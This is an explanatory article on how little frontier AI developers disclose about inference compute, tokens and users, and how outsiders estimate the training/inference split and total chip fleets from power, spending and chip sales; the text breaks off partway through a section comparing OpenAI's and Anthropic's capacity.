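# The scarcity of public data on AI inference compute and usage

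## What has to be counted, and what companies disclose

Developers of artificial intelligence such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on very large numbers of specialized chips. The industry uses "compute" to mean both the calculation these chips perform and the chips themselves. Compute is used broadly for two things: training, which sets or adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, and inference, which runs a trained model to produce output for customers or for the developer itself. Developers publish little about how they divide compute between the two, how much text their models process or how many people use them. Outsiders estimate these figures from power disclosures, company accounts, occasional announcements, prices and chip sales.

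### One request from input to output

Suppose someone pastes a 1,500-word lease into a chatbot and asks whether they can end it early. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is often only part of a word. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts it at three to four characters of English, or about 0.75 words, so the lease is about 2,000 tokens. The developer adds its own standing instructions, say another 1,000 tokens. These are the same for every user, so the servers can process them once, store the result and reuse it. Tokens handled this way are called cached input.

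Inference then runs in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once. In decode, they produce the output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. If the chatbot runs on a reasoning model, one trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, the user never sees much of the output. For example, the model might write 1,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 300-word answer, which is 400 tokens.

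The token count for one question about a lease is 400 if one counts only what the user sees, 1,900 with the hidden reasoning, and 4,900 with the input as well. The choice matters because providers disclose selectively and, as Litowitz and colleagues point out, some definitions cover only output while others cover everything processed. Developers also tend to charge different prices for input, cached input and output, so anyone converting revenue into tokens needs a blended price, which is the average price per token weighted by each kind's share of the total.

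The amount of work per token also varies, so a token count is of little use for estimating compute unless one knows which model produced the tokens. Litowitz and colleagues give a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours of electricity per output token, depending on the size of the model. At those rates, the 1,900 output tokens in the example would take about 0.2 to 3.8 watt-hours.

A company's software could instead have sent the request through an API router, a service that passes developers' requests to many model providers and can count the traffic it carries. Or a cloud company might have run the model on its own service, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. This is called third-party inference, and it means that a developer's model can process tokens on hardware that should be counted as another company's. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon,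 Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), but Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each.

### Owned, used, used for inference, produced

Estimating a company's token output from the chips it owns requires separate evidence of how many chips it uses, what share of that use is inference, and how many tokens that inference produces.

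Who owns AI hardware is a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta own huge amounts of hardware, but their frontier labs (the teams building their most capable models) get only part of it. Epoch AI has also concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. Leasing further complicates the link between ownership and use. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic used to buy computing mainly as a service but now increasingly leases the equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Public information on ownership consists mostly of outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's database of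 chip owners.

The best direct evidence on chips used comes from OpenAI, the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported capacity as electrical power, with roughly 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Such figures can mean IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or can include cooling and other overhead. To compare companies with different hardware, analysts convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among its lab, its cloud customers and its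 other products. All of these figures measure capacity, not how many hours the chips were busy.

Less is public about how much of companies' compute goes to inference. Reported figures suggest that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 did. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending separates R&D compute from other compute for only three developers: Anthropic, based on press reports, and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

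Companies disclose how many tokens they produce only in scattered announcements. In February 2024 OpenAI said that it was generating about 100 billion words a day. By mid-2025 Google's models were processing some 980 trillion tokens a month. Litowitz and colleagues cite both figures, which are not directly comparable because the first counts words written and the second counts tokens processed. Worldwide totals are modeled estimates rather than measurements. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an attempt to model how many tokens the world's chips could serve, with supply growing three- to fourfold a year and demand apparently growing about tenfold.

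### Where a developer's compute goes

Dividing compute into training and inference is a good first description of what the chips do, but it is too coarse for accounting because a developer's compute can go to at least six kinds of work.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later training, often called post-training, makes the model useful, partly with example answers and partly with reinforcement learning. Researchers also run experiments for both stages, trying out ideas at smaller scales and sometimes training whole models that the company never releases. Evaluation means testing models, including for dangerous abilities. Internal use is the developer's use of its own models, for example as research or coding agents. Service to customers covers chatbots and requests from other companies' software.

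Two other terms overlap with the categories in this list. The final training run produces the released version of a model. It includes pretraining and later training, but not the experiments that preceded them. R&D compute is all compute used to create models, including final runs, experiments and the generation of training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up between about 10% and 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Subtracting the cost of a final training run from a company's total compute spending would therefore greatly overestimate inference spending, because the remainder also includes the rest of R&D.

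Developers may not have clear figures of their own either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want developers to track how they divide compute among activities, but list the systems for classifying it as work that remains to be done. They also expect the split to change, because compute could shift toward internal inference, the category least visible to outsiders, if AI takes over more of the research.

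### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Some work is both training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the tokens come from the attempts. In a hypothetical run with 100,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model would generate 32 billion tokens, none of them for customers. The chips do the same work to generate these tokens as to answer a customer's question, and only the parameter adjustment is training in the narrow sense.

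Synthetic data raises the same difficulty. A developer runs one model to write text or worked solutions, then trains another model on them. The first step is mechanically inference, but it is done only to build a model. Evaluation is similar, since testing a model means running it.

So there are two ways to sort. One can go by purpose and ask whether the work helps create a model or serves someone who wants an answer. Or one can go by operation and ask whether the chips are running a trained model or changing its parameters. Here is an invented developer that spends 100 units on compute in a year:

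| Item | Units | Purpose | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 8 | R&D | Training |
| Reinforcement learning, adjusting parameters | 3 | R&D | Training |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 9 | R&D | Inference |
| Synthetic data | 6 | R&D | Inference |
| Experiments (treated as all training, for simplicity) | 20 | R&D | Training |
| Evaluation | 4 | R&D | Inference |
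| Internal use | 10 | Mixed | Inference |
| Service to customers | 40 | Service | Inference |

If inference means only service to customers, its share is 40%. Including internal use raises it to 50%. Counting synthetic data and the reinforcement learning attempts as inference brings it to 65%, and adding evaluation brings it to 69%. Two analysts with the same perfect data could therefore report 40% and 69%, both using defensible definitions.

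Published estimates mostly classify compute by purpose. Epoch AI's description of OpenAI's split separates research and training from inference to serve products, and Denain and Wu count synthetic data as R&D. By that convention, the 15 units for reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data count as R&D, even though the operation is inference. Internal use is still hard to classify, because a coding agent that helps build the next model is R&D by purpose, while one that drafts the legal department's letters is not, and the two may well run on the same servers.

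The convention causes problems when someone estimates compute from token counts. A count of every token a company's models process could include the reinforcement learning attempts, synthetic data and employees' agents that a count from a customer billing system would leave out. Comparing that full count with a purpose-based compute share mixes two definitions, and the result will look like a finding about efficiency.

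Most of the evidence on the split is in dollars, and Denain and Wu warn that spending is not the same as arithmetic performed. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and how close they come depends on the work. Final training runs keep the hardware busy, experiments lose time to failed jobs and debugging, and inference uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. If a developer spends the same amount on training and inference, at the same hourly price per chip, but training reaches 30% of peak speed and inference reaches 10%, then inference accounts for half of the spending and a quarter of the operations.

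### What the newest disclosures contain

The fullest recent disclosure is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. It gave outsiders their first largely audited view of the company's finances, and it is a real advance on leaks and press reports. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023, as You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, sets out. Scaled up to a year, that quarter comes to close to $40 billion. (Such scaled-up figures are common in the industry. A "run rate" usually takes a recent month or week as its base.)

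Usage is hard to infer from this spending. Parekh calculates in *AI* (2026) that for every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that fall may reflect a lower cost of serving customers. But the investment research firm Sacra notes that the expense includes spending beyond serving customer requests, so the ratio would also fall if revenue simply outgrew research. The ratio rose to about 58 cents in the third quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly trace much of the swing in that quarter's results to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost Anthropic far more than its long-term contracts do. So although compute costs rose 77% in three months, Anthropic did not necessarily have 77% more chips.

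Sacra counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller ones. These figures don't show the number of users, since one large account may cover thousands of employees. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models processed for customers, or its revenue and costs per token. It also doesn't disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. This is a serious omission because the company typically signs such contracts 12 to 18 months ahead.

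As of early December 2026, no leading developer publishes a regular, comparable series covering all three of tokens, users, and the split between R&D and inference. OpenAI has disclosed power, Anthropic has disclosed spending and customers, and Google has announced token totals. A figure from Google cannot substitute for a missing one from Anthropic. Even if all three companies published token totals, the totals would not currently be comparable, because the industry has no common definition of a token.

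## Why the split matters, and how accurate an estimate must be

The proportions in which developers divide their compute change, so knowing a company's total isn't enough to work out the split. Several practical questions depend on that split, such as which models a law covers, when chips will run short and how much AI research AI systems now do themselves. Some of these questions need a precise figure, while a rough trend is enough for others.

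### What pushes compute toward inference

Reasoning models use more tokens per answer. In the lease example, hidden reasoning raised the output from 400 tokens to 1,900, and the chips do that extra work for every question. Developers accept this because reasoning can replace a good deal of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. As an illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training might match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

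Deployment is growing too. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, points out that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, developers need close to 100 times the compute to serve them. But the compute used to train a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares training and inference using emissions figures for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Training it emitted 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and answering one request emitted at least 368 milligrams, so about 137 million requests would match the emissions from training. A service handling a billion requests a day would reach that number in a little over three hours.

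Developers also train smaller models on more data so that inference takes less compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes roughly two. A developer that halves a model's size and doubles its training data therefore uses the same compute for training and half as much per token at inference. The model will be somewhat worse than it could have been, because any training budget has a best balance of size and data, which researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after a DeepMind model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models' size relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size has fallen by about half every 15 months.

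Smaller models directly reduce inference compute because they use less of it per token. They shift compute toward inference only if this efficiency leads people to use many more tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues think this may happen, and compare it to the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal increased total coal consumption.

### The argument for similar budgets

Shortly after OpenAI's February 2024 announcement about its daily output, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* used it to make a quick comparison of inference and training compute. At 100 billion tokens a day, OpenAI's models would generate about 36 trillion a year. Language models of the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, because it also requires a backward pass, which works out how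 to adjust the parameters and takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. Training therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for a year of inference.

These numbers are now only of historical interest, and they were crude even at the time. OpenAI's figure was in words, and 100 billion words a day is about 133 billion tokens a day, or 49 trillion a year. It covered the models' output but not their input. The comparison also ignored that OpenAI served several models of different sizes.

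The more lasting part of the argument is a reason to expect the two budgets to be similar. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, but could get answers of the same quality with ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute. It would then use 10 units on each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A developer that used far more compute on training than on inference could likewise reduce its total by training with less compute and using more for inference.

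More generally, let T be training compute and I be total inference compute while the model is in use. Assume performance depends on T × I^k, so a 1% increase in inference compute helps as much as a k% increase in training compute. The developer wants to reach a given performance as cheaply as possible.

1. Fixed performance means that T × I^k equals some constant c, so T = c / I^k.
2. Total compute is then c / I^k + I.
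3. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to I is zero, so 1 − k × c / I^(k+1) = 0.
4. Multiplying by I gives I = k × c / I^k. Since c / I^k is T, this means **I = kT**.

Inference's share of the total is therefore k / (1 + k). If k is 1, the developer should spend equally on training and inference. Epoch AI notes that this result only requires the trade-off to hold near the point where the developer operates, not over a wide range.

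The number of users does not appear in the result, which is surprising given Heim's point about deployment. If k is 1 and usage grows 100-fold, a developer that changes nothing will need 100 times as much inference compute. It would minimize total compute by training with ten times as much compute and using a tenth as much inference compute per request, so that both budgets grow tenfold. But this requires training a new model, and until that model is ready, a surge in use does shift the split toward inference.

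Two estimates indicate the size of k. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI reviewed methods of trading between training and inference compute. By their rule of thumb, cutting training compute by 90% takes somewhat more than ten times the inference compute; Ruiloba Portilla gives their range as 10 to 100 times. Ruiloba Portilla also made a newer estimate from GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

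Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute here, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and so uses less compute per token. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about 3.2 times smaller, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.6 times the inference compute.

| Inference needed if training falls to a tenth | Basis | k | Inference share |
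|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, adjusted for model size | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's simplifying assumption | 1.0 | 50% |
| 14 times | Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 0.86 | 46% |
| 25 times | Ruiloba Portilla's stated ratio | 0.71 | 42% |
| 100 times | Upper end of the 2023 range | 0.5 | 33% |

These estimates of the trade-off differ by a factor of more than 20, but the inference share ranges only from 33% to 60%. For one budget to be ten times the other, k would have to be about 10 or 0.1, and none of the evidence supports either value.

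### What would break the result

The formula gives the split that minimizes total compute, but developers have little reason to hit it exactly. If k is 1, a developer that uses three times as much compute on one side as on the other needs only about 15% more in total than the minimum. A company that wants to release a model early, or that misjudges demand, could easily accept that increase.

A more serious problem is that developers may exhaust the trade-off, which Epoch AI considers the most plausible way for its conclusion to fail. A model can only shrink so far. One estimate that Ruiloba Portilla cites puts the critical size at around 30% of Chinchilla-optimal, and other work finds that models below a certain size never learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on. If developers have already cut the compute needed to run their models as far as they can and usage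 keeps growing, inference will dominate compute use. Epoch AI also lists some smaller complications: inference may face tighter memory bandwidth limits, and compute gets cheaper over time, which favors using it later.

It's also easy to apply the formula to the wrong quantity. T is the compute that goes into the model customers use, which is roughly the final training run. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs make up about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending, so a developer that splits its spending evenly between R&D and inference would spend roughly four to ten times as much on inference as on final runs. T could instead stand for all R&D compute, but experiments also improve later models, which will have more users. A fast-growing developer would therefore spend heavily on R&D relative to its current number of customers, and the formula has no term for growth.

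Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 to inference, and Meta reported 65% for a language model in 2022, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. None of these differs from an even split by a factor of ten, so Epoch AI's loose prediction has held up. It is a useful check on estimates in which one side dwarfs the other, but assuming 50% for Anthropic would have overstated its spending on serving customers by more than half.

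### Laws that count only training

The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, together with revenue, to identify the firms that must meet its transparency requirements. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute means a more capable model. But a developer or user can also get better results from the same model by running it for longer during inference, which weakens the link between training compute and capability.

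*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites evidence that ten times the inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. With ten times the inference, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

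How much this matters depends on where developers use the inference. If they use it in deployment, every strong answer is expensive. If inference per task rises a hundredfold, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, which limits how quickly a new model can affect the world. But someone who wants only a few answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, could still afford them.

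Developers can also use inference during training, by having a model work at length on hard problems to create synthetic data. The next model can then produce similar answers with less compute, and the developer can repeat the process. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have built its o3 model partly in this way, using output from the earlier o1. It's unclear how to apply a threshold to such a model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its data. Including it could raise the total considerably, and outsiders usually don't know enough to calculate the total with or without it.

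Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the project does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. MIRI has a particular interest in whether training thresholds still work, because it has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Ruiloba Portilla took public results on four benchmarks, grouped them by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the top ten scores in each group.

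Two findings support the use of thresholds. In every release period in the data, scores level off as models use more tokens. Models with more training compute also score higher at any given number of tokens. More inference therefore can't raise a small model's performance without limit. The benefit also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific coding test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench.

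The evidence better supports Ord's second concern, about inference during training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of generating training data. Public data doesn't show whether developers are repeatedly training models on data generated by earlier ones.

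I would be cautious with the reassuring half of this analysis too.

Few public results exist for any given combination of training compute, tokens and date, so the groups mix older and newer models. Better training methods could therefore explain some of the differences. For most closed models, the training compute is itself an estimate by outsiders.

A recent disclosure showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining results over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,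 2026). In a reply there, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and now thinks several of them were below 10^26.

A frontier model can therefore fall below California's threshold, though its developer may still be covered because of another model. Training compute is also a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The later gains came largely from reinforcement learning.

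The best argument for keeping the thresholds is that they were never meant to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), want regulators to use them as a first filter. A model over the line would trigger notification and closer examination, such as testing, and the results would decide which safeguards it needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Such a filter can tolerate some errors, but it must catch the models that matter, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10^26 may now miss some of them.

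However, lowering the threshold would add to the number of models regulators have to handle, which is already expected to grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Since better training methods are a reason to lower the thresholds and the growing number of models is a reason to raise them, adding a second criterion, such as tested capability, seems more promising than changing the threshold.

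### How accurate is accurate enough

Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You's calculations, so it doubles in about six months at Anthropic and in under eight at OpenAI. An accurate figure that is half a year old can therefore be as misleading as a current one that is off by a factor of two.

Trends are easier to estimate than levels. If an analyst's method always gives twice the true value, a rise from 10 to 30 will appear as a rise from 20 to 60, and the growth rate will still be right. This works only if the estimates are always off by the same factor. If a company starts counting internal use halfway through the series, for example, the trend will be wrong too.

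For **training thresholds**, an estimate accurate to within a factor of two is enough for most models, but not for those within a factor of two of the threshold. An estimate of 5 × 10^25 puts a model safely above the EU's threshold, while a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 could be on either side. The company-wide split between training and inference is a poor way to get such an estimate, because the share of R&D that goes to final runs is uncertain by more than a factor of two. If any Opus 4 model was in fact below 10^26, Nesov's guess was too high by at least a factor of three and put that model on the wrong side of California's threshold. For the broader question of whether thresholds still track capability, a trend would be enough.

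**Forecasting compute shortages** requires estimates of both current demand and its growth rate, and the growth rate matters more. At the rates mentioned earlier, demand for tokens rises about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, so an estimate of current demand that is off by a factor of two moves the predicted date of a shortage by seven to nine months. By comparison, if supply is now four times demand and grows 3.5-fold a year, a shortage arrives in about 1.3 years if demand grows tenfold a year, but in almost four years if it grows fivefold.

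Annual averages can also hide shortages that last for hours. Heim notes that inference peaks when people are awake, while training runs continuously. In March 2026, some heavy users of Claude reported reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic said that users would reach the limits faster at peak times. A developer can relieve such a shortage by moving chips from research to inference, so forecasting a company's shortages also requires knowing roughly how it splits its compute.

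**Energy planning** depends mainly on total power, and an estimate that could be off by a factor of two is usually too coarse for it. Scientific American cites a projection by the International Energy Agency that data centers' electricity use worldwide will double by 2030, so an error of that size would be as large as the entire projected increase. For a single site, a utility needs a much more accurate figure, which it can get from the company's application for a connection.

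The split matters for when and where data centers draw power. If inference makes up 30% of a site's load and falls by half at night, the total load falls by 15%. At a 60% share, the total falls by 30%, unless the operator uses the idle chips for research. Inference also depends less on a single enormous site than large pretraining runs do, as Ord points out, so a shift toward inference could spread demand across more places. Knowing the direction of the trend is probably enough for long-range decisions about where to build.

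**Detecting AI-driven research** depends more on measuring the trend consistently than on measuring the level accurately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking, among other things, how much of the company's R&D is done by AI and how the company allocates compute. AI-driven work took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Even a rough series of estimates would show a rise to 50%, but outsiders whose estimates could each be off by a factor of two in either direction could not detect a rise to 20%.

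Limits on research would require much more accurate estimates. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers slow down by capping the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, for example at 15%. If an outside estimate of 15% could be off by a factor of two, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, half the cap, to 30%, twice the cap. They therefore want companies to log their own computing jobs and have an independent auditor verify the totals.

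## Estimating a developer's total compute from power, spending and chips

Dividing a developer's compute into research and inference first requires a total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), first published in September, provides the most thorough public estimates. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier lab) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). For each company, Epoch AI converts the best available evidence, which may be electrical power, spending or a count of chips, into H100e.

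A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100e, because each has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. The other inputs are much less certain. Epoch AI gives each one a range, draws a random value from every range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. It reports the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as the interval. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork, so even a narrow interval is reliable only if the ranges are.

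### From gigawatts to chips

Turning the 1.9 gigawatts (GW) that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 into chips takes five steps:

1. **Find the IT power.** Epoch AI allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts (MW) either way, for a small error in OpenAI's own total, and for a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overhead. The median moves from 1,900 to 1,950 MW.
2. **Work out which chips OpenAI added.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so old chips stay in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, weighted by power. If Nvidia sold a million chips that need 1,500 watts and a million that need 1,000, the larger chips would get 60% of the new power.
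3. **Allow for the deployment lag.** Chips start work somewhere between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. This matters for 2025 because Nvidia was switching from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to the faster Blackwell generation. A longer lag means fewer Blackwells in OpenAI's fleet at the end of the year.
4. **Find the power per chip.** An H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts. For the GB200, a common Blackwell version, it is 1,833 watts. Other IT equipment adds about 14%, which brings them to 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
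5. **Convert to H100e.** One megawatt can run 688 H100s, which is 688 H100e. It can also run 478 GB200s, each worth 2.53 H100e, for a total of about 1,210.

A simplified version of the calculation comes close to the published result. It uses OpenAI's figures for all three years without the adjustments in step 1. It also assumes that Blackwell chips used two-thirds of the power added in 2025, which roughly fits the ratio of Hopper to Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model.

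| Part of OpenAI's fleet | IT power | H100e per MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the end of 2023 | 200 MW | 515 | 103,000 |
| Added in 2024, all Hopper | 400 MW | 688 | 275,000 |
| Added in 2025, Hopper | 433 MW | 688 | 298,000 |
| Added in 2025, Blackwell | 867 MW | 1,210 | 1,049,000 |
| **Total** | **1,900 MW** | | **1,725,000** |

The full model gives 1.74 million H100e.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the chip mix. OpenAI's 2025 additions would come to about 0.9 million H100e if they were all Hoppers and almost 1.6 million if they were all Blackwells. Nvidia's sales mix is itself an estimate. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue between chip types and divides by their likely prices. For the period up to October 2025, this gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, while Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells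 outside China. If Nvidia's numbers are right, the model probably somewhat underestimates how many Blackwells OpenAI had, and therefore its compute.

### From dollars to chips

Nobody has published a power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI starts from the company's spending. The news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic's cloud computing cost $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Dividing a year's spending by the price of an H100e gives the average fleet during that year. But Anthropic was growing quickly, so its fleet at the end of the year was much larger than the average.

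What the method needs is the rate of spending on December 31, 2024. Suppose that this rate grew smoothly by a factor of 2.72 a year, which is $6.8 billion divided by $2.5 billion. Let R be the rate at the end of 2024, in dollars per year. Then t years earlier the rate was R / 2.72^t, and adding this up over the whole of 2024 gives

R × (1 − 1/2.72) / ln 2.72 ≈ 0.63R.

Setting 0.63R equal to $2.5 billion gives a rate of about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic's spending probably rose faster later in 2025, which means it was still lower at the start of that year, and settles on $3.58 billion. A year has 8,760 hours, and the assumed price is $1.95 per H100e-hour, so the estimate is

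**$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e**,

with a 90% interval from 145,000 to 298,000. Using the annual total of $2.5 billion instead would have given 146,000, about 30% too low.

The hourly price is less certain than the spending. One-year H100 rentals fell to a little over $2 an hour during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, since it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, but its bill may also have covered more than chips. The estimate would be 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and 163,000 at $2.50.

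Prices now vary much more, which makes the method less reliable for 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $22.4 billion. Surveys from August 2025 suggest long-term prices of about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. But Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. Epoch AI takes these to be about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's spending would pay for 1.7 million H100e at $1.50 but fewer than 600,000 at $4.50, about half of what the company probably already had at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays a mixture of prices, so anyone repeating the calculation for 2026 should separate its long-term contracts from its expensive short-term ones, at least roughly.

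### Checking the methods against each other

OpenAI is the only company in this group for which both methods work well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, the same as Anthropic in 2025, and $16.3 billion in 2025.

| OpenAI's fleet | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

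The power and spending methods give medians for 2025 that are 6% apart. For 2024, the spending method's median is about a third higher. Rounding could change the 0.6 GW figure by only about 8%, so it can't explain that gap. The intervals overlap, though. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power for the exact dates being estimated, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

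The choice of method affects estimates of compute growth more than estimates of the 2025 level. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method, but 3.2-fold by the spending method. Someone who estimated compute from spending one year and from power the next would get a growth rate that partly reflects the change of method.

The agreement for 2025 is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI did not say whether its gigawatts were IT power or included cooling, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) assumed IT power partly because that fit the spending estimate better. If the figure included cooling, the power estimate could be up to about 30% lower. Even then it would be 1.2 million, which is still inside the interval from spending, so the two methods broadly support each other.

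### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. Reported spending suggests a much larger gap, since Anthropic's $6.8 billion is only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion.

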